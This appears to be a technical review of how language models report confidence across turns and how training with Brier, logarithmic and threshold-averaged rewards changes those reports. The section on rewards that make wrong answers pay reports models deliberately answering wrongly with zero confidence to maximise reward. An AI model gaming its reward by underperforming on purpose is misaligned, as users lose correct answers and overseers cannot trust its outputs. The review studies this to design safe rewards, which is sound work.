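The basin condition excludes a model that repeats its last rating, but the definition still covers another case without any pull. Suppose a model writes 95 with a probability of 0.97 every time, whatever came before. If both bounds are 0.05, then 95 is an attractor, and every other value is in its basin because the model usually jumps to 95 in one step. This is the rival explanation for repeated high reports, in which the model has a fixed preference for certain tokens and its earlier ratings don't affect later ones. A return to 95 is therefore weak evidence of a pull unless the path back depends on the starting value.

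Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured how strong attraction was. They passed texts through chains of 50 rewrites and fitted a line, final = I + s × initial, to properties such as toxicity and length. If the slope s is 0, every chain ends at the same value. For confidence, the line final = 76 + 0.2 × initial would turn 20 into 80 and 80 into 92, and only 95 would stay unchanged. But a model that always writes 95 also has a slope of 0, so telling it apart from a model that gradually converges on 95 requires looking at the steps in between as well as the endpoints.

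Ko and Geiping's study of debates between models shows how a measure of attraction can mislead. Their separation score divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But if W is a model's spread and D is the distance between the two centres, the score equals

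1 + (W(neighbour) + D²) / W(model),

which can't be below 1. Two models with identical sets of replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. A low score is still possible for separate regions if the neighbour's replies are tightly grouped. The study's repeated debates, which ended in similar places, are better evidence of attraction.

A disturbance test also needs a control, because repeated runs differ even without a disturbance. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted up to 400 tokens of outside text during the run. As many as 67% of these loops ended in a different cluster of texts from a matching undisturbed loop. But 35% of undisturbed pairs also ended in different clusters, so the inserted text accounted for only about 32 percentage points.

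The change lasted more often when the loop kept its full history. With 400 inserted tokens, about 36% of loops left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end when only the latest 12,000 characters were kept, compared with about 50% when everything was kept. An apparent return may therefore only mean that the inserted text is no longer in what the model reads. A low confidence rating that stays in the conversation can keep influencing every later report.

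### Confidence during debates

Some of the largest changes in stated confidence over several turns come from debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten now-outdated models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. They also ran three sets of 60 debates in which each model faced a copy of itself.

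| Set-up | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies, told the opponent is equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, with ratings visible to both sides | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| Copies, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

Confidence ratings rose in every set-up, even though they should average 50 because only one side can win a debate. An attractor near the top could cause this, but if it exerted a simple pull, the increases would shrink as the ratings approached it. In debates between different models, the second increase was larger than the first (5.6 points against 4.8), so three rounds can't show where the rise would stop, or whether it would.

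The self-debates in which models were told their chance of winning was 50% come closest to a test with a planted rating. These models' ratings rose too, but they didn't converge with those in the other self-debates. The gap between their ratings and those of models told only that their opponent was equally capable grew from 14 points to 18. This is evidence against a strong pull towards one value, but it isn't decisive, because the 50% was true of the debate and may have stayed in the models' context throughout.

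The debates also added new arguments in every round. If a model's own latest speech persuaded it, its rating would rise even without any tendency to return to a particular number.

### Asking again

Repeated questioning adds less new material to a conversation than a debate does. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three commercial models 15 questions each and followed every question with four neutral requests, such as to elaborate or explain the reasoning. As a control, Harshavardhan also asked each model the same questions five times in separate conversations.

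Between the first and fifth turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, both changes too small to distinguish from chance. In separate conversations, no model's average changed by more than 0.6 points. Claude's confidence fell mainly on open-ended questions, from about 87% to 78%. On factual and technical questions, all three models stayed near 98–100%.

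Either a fixed preference or an attractor at the top of the scale would produce these steady high reports, because nothing pushed the reports away from the top. The sample is also very small. The calibration results are doubtful because Gemini's expected calibration error fell from 0.327 in the first conversation to 0.005 in the second, even though the conversations were separate and Gemini had no access to the first one during the second.

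*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found larger changes in Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on 200 trivia questions. The table shows how the average, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed after different follow-up messages.

| Follow-up message | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| "Again, briefly" | −0.01 |
| Request to answer again and keep the answer unless sure it was wrong | −0.10 |
| Agreement, with a request to answer again | −0.10 |
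| Challenge with the correct answer | −0.15 |
| Challenge with a wrong answer | −0.17 |

Tran attributes the fall mainly to the number of turns. But "Again, briefly" also adds a turn and had almost no effect, so the wording seems to matter more. The fall was also specific to this model, since Microsoft's Phi-4 became more confident after all four of the longer messages. Qwen's confidence averaged only 0.28 before the follow-up, although it got 59% of the questions right. Other studies of Qwen models report much higher confidence, so the rating request or the method for extracting the number may have affected the results.

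The model's wrong answers were much more stable than its confidence. Of 81 errors that survived one repeated question, only three had become correct by the tenth turn. In a fresh conversation, the model corrected none of the 81, which was almost certain in advance because Tran always took the model's most probable token. The result still illustrates the rival explanation, that a model can repeat an output without any influence from its earlier turns.

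Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an extra turn from the effect of new information in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*. Four Llama and Qwen models guessed a hidden object or city from a series of hints and rated their confidence in each guess. The researchers then replaced the latest hint with an exchange that added no information, such as asking whether the hint was valid and answering yes.

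Across 16 comparisons, the empty exchange changed average stated confidence by between −5.3 and +3.4 points, with seven rises and nine falls. Real hints raised it in 13 of the 16, by up to 12.5 points, which a strict habit of writing the same number can't explain. Still, average confidence stayed high after a real hint, at between 60% and 92%, while the models' overall accuracy was only 13% to 34%.

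### Challenges and planted numbers

Disputing a model's answer affects its stated confidence more than asking the question again. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade three small models to change their answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence rose in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.22 to 0.42.

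Expected calibration error (ECE) could rise after persuasion if the models kept reporting the same high confidence while their right answers turned into wrong ones. But ECE doesn't measure whether stated confidence went up or down, and the results differ between studies. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.58 after persuasion, whereas Tran found that it fell from 0.50 to 0.38.

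A model's own doubts can also act as a disturbance. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) measured the confidence of vision-language models just before and after each expression of hesitation in their reasoning. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49% for VL-Calibration, and it did not fall systematically in either model. This is consistent with a fixed preference, although "wait" and similar phrases may be a habit of style rather than a sign of real doubt.

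Planting a false statement in the model's own turn comes closer to testing for an attractor. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with answers in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, and asked for a final choice. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time, so it didn't just copy what the conversation attributed to it.

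The main experiment used harder questions, about the latitude of cities. Seeing its own earlier answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer by 0.21. This was internal confidence, measured from token probabilities, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a written rating. A planted rating would be harder to correct than a planted answer, because the model can check which number is even but not whether its confidence should be 20 or 80.

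Anchoring is the effect of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), such numbers typically had no effect on the estimates of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B when it had learned the true quantity, but its estimates of invented quantities nearly matched them. A planted confidence rating might likewise have no effect on a model that has a settled estimate of its own confidence, while a model without one might copy the rating.

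Owusu and Feldman (2026) found in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* that Llama and Qwen models resisted anchors more when they were confident, even if they were wrong. High anchors also had more influence than low ones. If the same is true of ratings, a planted 80 would influence the model's answer more than a planted 20, which could look like a pull towards the top of the scale.

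### An experiment to separate habit from pull

Researchers don't seem to have inserted a false confidence rating and then tracked whether a model's later reports return to their usual value. The experiment would be simple. The model would answer a few hundred questions, chosen so that its internal confidence ranges from low to high. For each question, the experimenter would keep the answer fixed, insert a rating of 20, 50 or 80 into the model's own turn, and then ask for a new rating ten times in the same neutral words.

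The experiment needs two controls. The first repeats the ten requests without a planted rating, because asking again may itself change the model's stated confidence. The second asks for a rating of the same answer in ten separate conversations, to measure the model's usual rating and how much it varies by chance.

The next table shows what four simple explanations predict for a model that usually reports 95. Each cell gives the reports after planted ratings of 20, 50 and 80, in that order.

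| Explanation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference for 95 | 95, 95, 95 | 95, 95, 95 | 95, 95, 95 | 95, 95, 95 |
| Pull that halves the distance to 95 each turn | 57.5, 72.5, 87.5 | 76.3, 83.8, 91.3 | 85.6, 89.4, 93.1 | 94.9, 95.0, 95.0 |
| Average of 95 and the planted rating | 57.5, 72.5, 87.5 | 57.5, 72.5, 87.5 | 57.5, 72.5, 87.5 | 57.5, 72.5, 87.5 |
| Copying the planted rating | 20, 50, 80 | 20, 50, 80 | 20, 50, 80 | 20, 50, 80 |

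A useful summary is the average report after a planted rating of 80 minus the average after a planted rating of 20, divided by 60. It is 0 at every turn for a fixed preference and 1 for copying. For the gradual pull, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 over successive turns. Assigning the planted ratings at random keeps question difficulty from distorting this measure. A simple correlation between successive reports would be misleading, because an easy question can get a high rating at every turn even if earlier ratings have no effect on later ones.

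The experimenter should also delete the planted rating after the first turn in half the conversations, leaving only the model's latest rating in view. If the model had been averaging the planted number with its usual 95, its reports should then move towards 95. They would jump there at once if the planted number had been the only earlier rating that affected them, but would approach it gradually, as in the second row of the table, if the model averages 95 with whatever rating it saw last. A fixed preference and ordinary anchoring could therefore combine to produce an attractor, without a separate mechanism that raises confidence.

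Rounding could hide small movements, so the experimenter should record the probability of every possible rating as well as the number the model writes. The experimenter should also compare the ratings the model settles on with its internal confidence. If reports return to 60 on doubtful questions and 95 on safe ones, the model is recovering a separate estimate for each question, which is what a user would want. The number 95 is an attractor in the relevant sense only if reports on the doubtful questions also drift back to it.

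## How models are trained to report confidence

Training can change the confidence a model reports, however the prompt is worded. Researchers have done this by training models on example answers with suitable confidence figures attached, by computing a loss from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, and by rewarding reports that match the outcome. Most of the newer methods rely on a property of the Brier score, which is that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability of being correct.

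### Why the Brier score favours an accurate report

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports a confidence of c. The expected Brier loss then splits in the same way as the average squared error in Murphy's formula:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The expected loss is smallest when the stated confidence c equals p, the true chance of being right, because p(1 − p) doesn't depend on c and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p.

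A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on c, the confidence the model reports. If the model's probability of being correct, p, is 0.6, the expected reward is 0.6 whether it writes 0.6, 0.95 or 0.1, so training doesn't move it from its usual number toward 0.6. If the reward is correctness minus the Brier loss, its expected value is p² − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. With p at 0.6, a report of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and a report of 0.95 earns about 0.24.

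### Training on target numbers

Supervised training needs a target for each answer, but nobody can observe the true chance that a single answer is right. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the target in that work was the model's measured accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires many answers, so one approach is to average over a group of similar questions. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that this treats all the questions in a group as equivalent, even if some are much harder.

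Another solution is to ask the same question many times. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then used the model's usual accuracy at that level of agreement as the target. For example, if answers with 80% agreement were right 65% of the time, the target would be about 0.65. This method needs an answer key only to convert agreement into accuracy.

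The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on a mix of expert multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), school maths (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). They tested it on new questions from those three sets and on three sets it hadn't seen in training.

| Test questions | In the training mixture | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
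| GSM8K | Yes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | No | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Discrimination improved on every set, although the gain on LegalBench could be due to chance. Calibration improved much less on unfamiliar subjects and got worse on TruthfulQA. The starting ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K is odd, because an overconfident model can have an ECE that high only if it gets at most a quarter of the questions right, which is very low for this model on school maths. The model may have had to answer without showing its working, so the large improvement on GSM8K might not apply to ordinary use.

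Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model on a different task, choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. This didn't help it rate single answers. On the three unfamiliar sets, AUROC stayed the same or fell slightly. If the model simply read out the same internal estimate for both tasks, practice comparing questions should have improved the ranking of its ratings, even if it didn't teach the model which numbers to write. Training on both tasks together worked best, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.79 and an ECE of 0.13 to 0.15 on the unfamiliar sets.

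The paper shows the distribution of reports as well as average error. Before training, the reports clustered around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and afterwards they varied much more. Some of that variety came from random noise, which the researchers added to the training targets to stop the model from memorising a few fixed values. The higher AUROC is therefore better evidence that the reports became more informative.

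### When the targets leave out doubt

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a later study by Cacioli, shows how much the choice of training examples matters. Cacioli had Google's Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and converted the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that training wouldn't teach it wrong answers.

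That filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, so the model could fit the training data well by always writing 95. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the share of reports near the maximum rose from 97.7% to 98.4%. The rules Cacioli had set in advance required stopping the project after this result.

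Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, as an exploratory test outside the original plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was only 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching the right target to each question.

The rescued model reported 5% confidence on 494 of the 1,000 new questions and 95% on 498. It was right on 22% of the answers it marked 5% and 77% of those it marked 95%, so both values were too extreme by about 17 or 18 points. The training targets were already polarised, since the model had got 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong. Still, 15% of the targets were in between, compared with fewer than 1% of the reports. Cacioli always took the most probable token, which may have hidden some intermediate values.

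The study compares the trained reports with "self-consistency" over ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. That comparison is misleading because this method counts how many of the ten answers are right, which requires the answer key. A fairer comparison is a probe of the original model's middle layer, which reached 0.837. The trained reports therefore still missed some of the information in the activations.

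Accuracy on the trivia questions fell by about 7.5 percentage points in both runs. Training on wrong answers can't be the main reason, since the filtered run excluded them. On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, accuracy rose from 54% to 77%. Confidence training on trivia is unlikely to have increased the model's knowledge that much, but it also changed the format of the answers, and Cacioli had to use a different program to read them.

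### A loss on the confidence tokens

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, doesn't need a target for each answer. After the model has answered, it looks at the probabilities of all the possible confidence values and calculates

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²,

where qᵢ is the probability of writing the value i, N is the top of the scale, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the average Brier loss over all the numbers the model might write. A model that gives 90 and 40 a probability of 0.5 each would have a loss of 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.485 on a wrong answer.

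If the true chance of being right is p, the expected loss is

Σ qᵢ (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p).

The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest to p. Splitting the probability evenly between reports of 40 and 80 when p is 0.6 gives the correct average but adds 0.04 to the expected loss. A weighted readout of the digits would therefore not improve perfectly trained reports, because all the probability would be on one number.

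The loss includes every value on the scale, so training can raise or lower the probability of 40 without the model having to write it. But the gradient for the logit of value i is qᵢ((y − i/N)² − loss), where qᵢ is the value's current probability, so the logit of a value with almost no probability hardly changes, even if that value would be the best report.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on four other sets, which cover maths, trivia, implicit reasoning and misconceptions. The averages for the other four sets are calculated from the paper's separate results.

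| Model | HotpotQA ECE before | HotpotQA ECE after | Other sets, ECE before | Other sets, ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

The method worked very well for Llama, but Qwen was still badly overconfident, even on the kind of question it had trained on. Training on percentages also generalized to verbal ratings. The models could rate their confidence in an answer as high, medium or low, and these labels separated right answers from wrong ones better than the labels from models trained with two older methods.

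The ECE figures don't show how many different confidence values the models used after training. Li and colleagues also plot accuracy at different confidence levels, which shows whether each level is accurate but not how many reports fall at that level.

### Rewarding the answer and the number together

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and a confidence, and the reward depends on both. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is correctness minus the Brier loss:

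R = y − (c − y)².

An answer given with a confidence of 1 earns a point if it is right and loses a point if it is wrong, while one given with a confidence of 0 scores 0 either way.

The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one, and a third with neither. The model was prompted to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then give its confidence as a number. The table includes runs without the uncertainty analysis, and its last column shows the average over six other question sets.

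| Training | Analysis of uncertainty | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | Yes | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward | Yes | 62.3% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness scored the same as if it had reported 100% confidence every time. At 63% accuracy, always reporting 100% gives an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which match the paper's figures. The RLCR reward reduced calibration error far more than asking for an analysis did, but it lowered accuracy by about one point.

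The ECE of 0.03 is low partly because the model can easily detect when a necessary paragraph is missing. A trivia question gives no comparable sign that the model lacks the information it needs. RLCR also improved calibration on maths, where there were no missing paragraphs to detect. After RLCR training on 15,000 maths problems, the model had an ECE of 0.10 on three maths sets, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward and 0.39 for the base model. Adding a short round of supervised training on 500 written analyses before RLCR lowered the ECE to 0.08, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 51% to 44%.

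On HotpotQA, the confidence reports trained with RLCR had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 for the average token probability of answers from the model trained only for correctness. A separate classifier trained to judge that model's answers reached an ECE of 0.07. RLCR's main advantage over the classifier was on other question sets, and it needs only one model.

Damani and colleagues' main results give average errors rather than the distribution of reported confidence, but the scores still imply some spread. A constant report of 0.62 would have had a Brier score of about 0.235. Lowering that to 0.21 with so little calibration error requires reports that typically differ from their average by about 15 points. Reports of only two values, such as 0.47 and 0.77, could do this, so the scores are not evidence that the model uses a finely graded scale.

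### Rewarding only the number

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic reward instead, ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its expected value, p ln(c) + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), is also highest at c = p. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer has a reward of −2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and −6.9 at 0.999. Because a wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 would have an infinite penalty, the researchers clipped c when calculating the reward, keeping it slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

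They also separated the answer from the confidence rating. The model answered first, and training then rewarded only the rating, a whole number from 0 to 10. The main experiment used Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, and they repeated it with four other models.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.677 | 0.879 |
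| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.562 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.582 | 0.893 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.598 | 0.907 |

Llama-3-8B's accuracy stayed at 63%. Its trained confidence reports separated right answers from wrong ones better than a probe (0.817) or agreement between samples (0.821). This is good evidence that a written number can convey most of the information in other signals. The two Qwen models ranked their answers very well but still had sizeable calibration errors, which a user could reduce by relabelling the numbers.

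This paper does show the distribution of reported confidence. Before training, most reports were 8 or higher. Afterwards, they covered a wider range that included low values. Reinforcement learning can therefore move a model's reports away from the top of the scale, at least for trivia questions and an 11-point scale.

The gains carried over unevenly to multiple-choice questions. On medical questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE also rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293.

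### Averaging over levels of risk

Another way to derive a reward starts from the decision to answer or abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least t. With t = 0.8, for example, a wrong answer loses four points, so a model needs to be right at least four times out of five.

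In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to train this behaviour directly. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a different threshold with each maths problem and rewarded it under the matching rule. This failed. The model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even when the threshold was 0 and a wrong answer carried no penalty.

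Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence c and left the decision to a fixed rule, which answers if c is at least t and abstains otherwise. They rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, and averaged the reward over every threshold from 0 to 1. For a right answer, this gives

∫₀ᶜ 1 dt + ∫꜀¹ (2t − 1) dt = 2c − c²,

and for a wrong answer it gives −c². Both equal y − (c − y)², the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Correctness minus the Brier loss is therefore also the average payoff for a user who might have any tolerance for risk. If thresholds close to 0 and 1 get more weight, the result is a logarithmic reward like the one in *Rewarding Doubt*, with a constant added for right answers.

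To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues compared the ratio of right to wrong answers across all thresholds with the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio improved by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The measure compares each model with itself, so the small model didn't necessarily make fewer mistakes than GPT-5.

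A model that gives every answer the same confidence would score 0 on this measure, because the thresholds would discard right and wrong answers in equal proportion. The small model's confidence must therefore have varied in a way that helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but the score is an average over thresholds, so it doesn't show how often the model gave each number. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions unlike its maths training, the model's calibration error was similar to that of the much larger Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

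### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

If the reward depends only on calibration, a model can get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. For example, if the reward is the negative Brier loss, this strategy gets a reward of 0, while a model that tries to answer correctly and accurately reports a 60% chance of being right gets an expected reward of −0.24.

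Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested how often models learn this trick. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards, each applied to the answer and the confidence together. The table shows the model's accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some source paragraphs removed. A question is easy if both paragraphs needed to answer it remain and hard if neither does.

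| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 + 0.19 ln(c) | 0.19 ln(1 − c) | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| 1 + ln(c) | ln(1 − c) | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ln(c) | ln(1 − c) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

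Doubling the weight of the squared error was enough to reduce accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. In some runs, the model ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the doubled weight, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the model's answer is correct. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model earns more by answering wrongly on purpose. When the full logarithmic score is added to correctness instead, deliberate errors earn more whenever p is below about 0.65.

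The incentive didn't always have this effect. Doubling the squared error hardly changed accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. Bani-Harouni and colleagues could use the logarithmic score alone because they fixed each answer before training the confidence, so a deliberate error could never raise the reward.

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe, meaning that they are proper and never lower for a right answer than for a wrong one at the same confidence. They also proved that all such rewards come from averaging over abstention thresholds, as Wu and colleagues did, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers. But a reward that is safe in theory can still lower accuracy. Under one that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, accuracy on the easy problems of a maths set was 33%, compared with 53% under the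 correctness reward.

Proper rewards with the same best report can also penalize misreported confidence differently. If the true chance is 0.6, the Brier score gives a penalty of 0.04 for reporting either 0.4 or 0.8. The reward with c + ln(1 − c) gives a penalty of about 0.04 for 0.4 and 0.08 for 0.8, so it discourages overconfidence more. In most experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more did produce less of it, which suggests that the choice of reward matters when training stops short of the ideal. Tan and colleagues report average error and, for four of the rewards, a coarse distribution of stated confidence, counted in ten bins.

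### What a coarse scale costs

These proofs let confidence take any value between 0 and 1, but a model usually has to choose from a list. Tan and colleagues showed that this hardly changes the incentive. Under a proper reward that rises with confidence when the answer is right and falls with confidence when it is wrong, the best available report is one of the two values on either side of the true chance of being right. On a scale with steps of 0.1, a model with a 64% chance of being right should report 0.6 or 0.7. The error is less than one step, as long as the true chance lies within the scale.

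Under the Brier score, a model choosing between two confidence values does best on average with the one nearer the true chance that its answer is correct, but under other rewards the farther one can be better. Suppose the two highest values on a scale are 0.9 and 0.995, and the true chance is 0.96. The logarithmic reward is higher on average for 0.9, even though 0.995 is closer, because the penalty for a wrong answer is much larger at 0.995.

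This theoretical result about incentives doesn't guarantee that training will find the best report, but it does mean that a coarse scale gives a model no reason to avoid intermediate values. If a model trained with one of these rewards still writes only 90 and 95 when its chance of being right is 60%, the scale isn't rewarding it for doing so.

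## Whether a concentrated starting point explains which training works

After reinforcement learning with a Brier-based reward, Qwen3-8B still mostly stated a few high confidence numbers, which could indicate an attractor. Wang and colleagues instead attribute this to the model's confidence prior, the distribution of its stated confidence before calibration training starts. If they are right, the high numbers persisted because the model rarely produced other numbers during training.

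### Why rare values gain probability slowly

Suppose a model has just written an answer and is choosing among several confidence values. It has a logit ηᵢ for each value cᵢ, which gives that value a probability of πᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ). If the answer has a chance p of being right and the reward is the negative Brier loss, the expected reward for writing cᵢ is

uᵢ = −(cᵢ − p)² − p(1 − p).

The expected reward over all the values is J = Σ πⱼuⱼ. Raising ηᵢ slightly increases πᵢ at a rate of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ at a rate of πᵢπⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

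∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

The bracket is positive for any value that scores above the model's current average. But πᵢ multiplies it, so a value that the model writes 2% of the time gets only a small update, however good it is. An extra reward for a correct answer doesn't change this, because the model has already written the answer when it writes the value.

In the next example, the answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model can write only 0.95, 0.50 or 0.10. The table gives the gradient on each value's logit, where a positive number raises that value's probability.

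| Value | Starting probability | Expected reward | Gradient from this start | Gradient from equal probabilities | Supervised gradient, target 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.4525 | −0.0043 | −0.027 | −0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.2500 | +0.0040 | +0.040 | +0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.4100 | +0.0004 | −0.013 | −0.01 |

The push towards 0.50, the best report, is a tenth as strong from the concentrated start as from equal probabilities. The concentrated start also makes 0.50 less likely to be sampled at all. Wang and colleagues drew eight answers per question at each training step. With the probabilities in the table, at least one of the eight would report 0.50 only 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸), compared with 96% from equal probabilities.

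A group that contains no 0.50 can still slightly raise the probability of 0.50. Penalising a 0.95 makes every other value more likely, but each value's logit again changes in proportion to its current probability.

These small gradients slow training but don't stop it. Suppose the model can write only 0.95 or 0.50, and each update adds the exact gradient to the logits. The probability that it writes 0.50 then takes about 140 updates to rise from 2% to 50%, and about 2,500 if it starts at 0.1%. Real learning rates would change both figures, but a much rarer value would still take much longer.

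This also shows why slow learning doesn't make 0.95 an attractor. If 0.95 had a probability of exactly 1, the gradient would be zero and the model would stay there, so 0.95 is a fixed point. But once 0.50 has any probability, the gradient moves the model further from 0.95, whereas an attractor would bring it back.

The derivation leaves out two features of real training. It treats each answer's logits as separate, although a real model uses the same weights for every question, so rewarding 0.50 on one question may also make it more likely on others. And real updates come from a few samples, so a rare value can lose probability by chance before there are enough samples to estimate its average reward.

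### Supervised training, ConfTuner and GRPO

Supervised training doesn't have this problem, because the experimenter supplies the target. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln π, where π is the probability the model gives the target value, and the gradient on that value's logit has size 1 − π. If the target is 0.50 and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, the gradient is 0.98, about 250 times the reinforcement-learning gradient in the example. This doesn't mean that supervised training is 250 times faster, because the two methods use different learning rates and common optimisers rescale gradients. The important difference is that the supervised gradient doesn't shrink as the target gets rarer.

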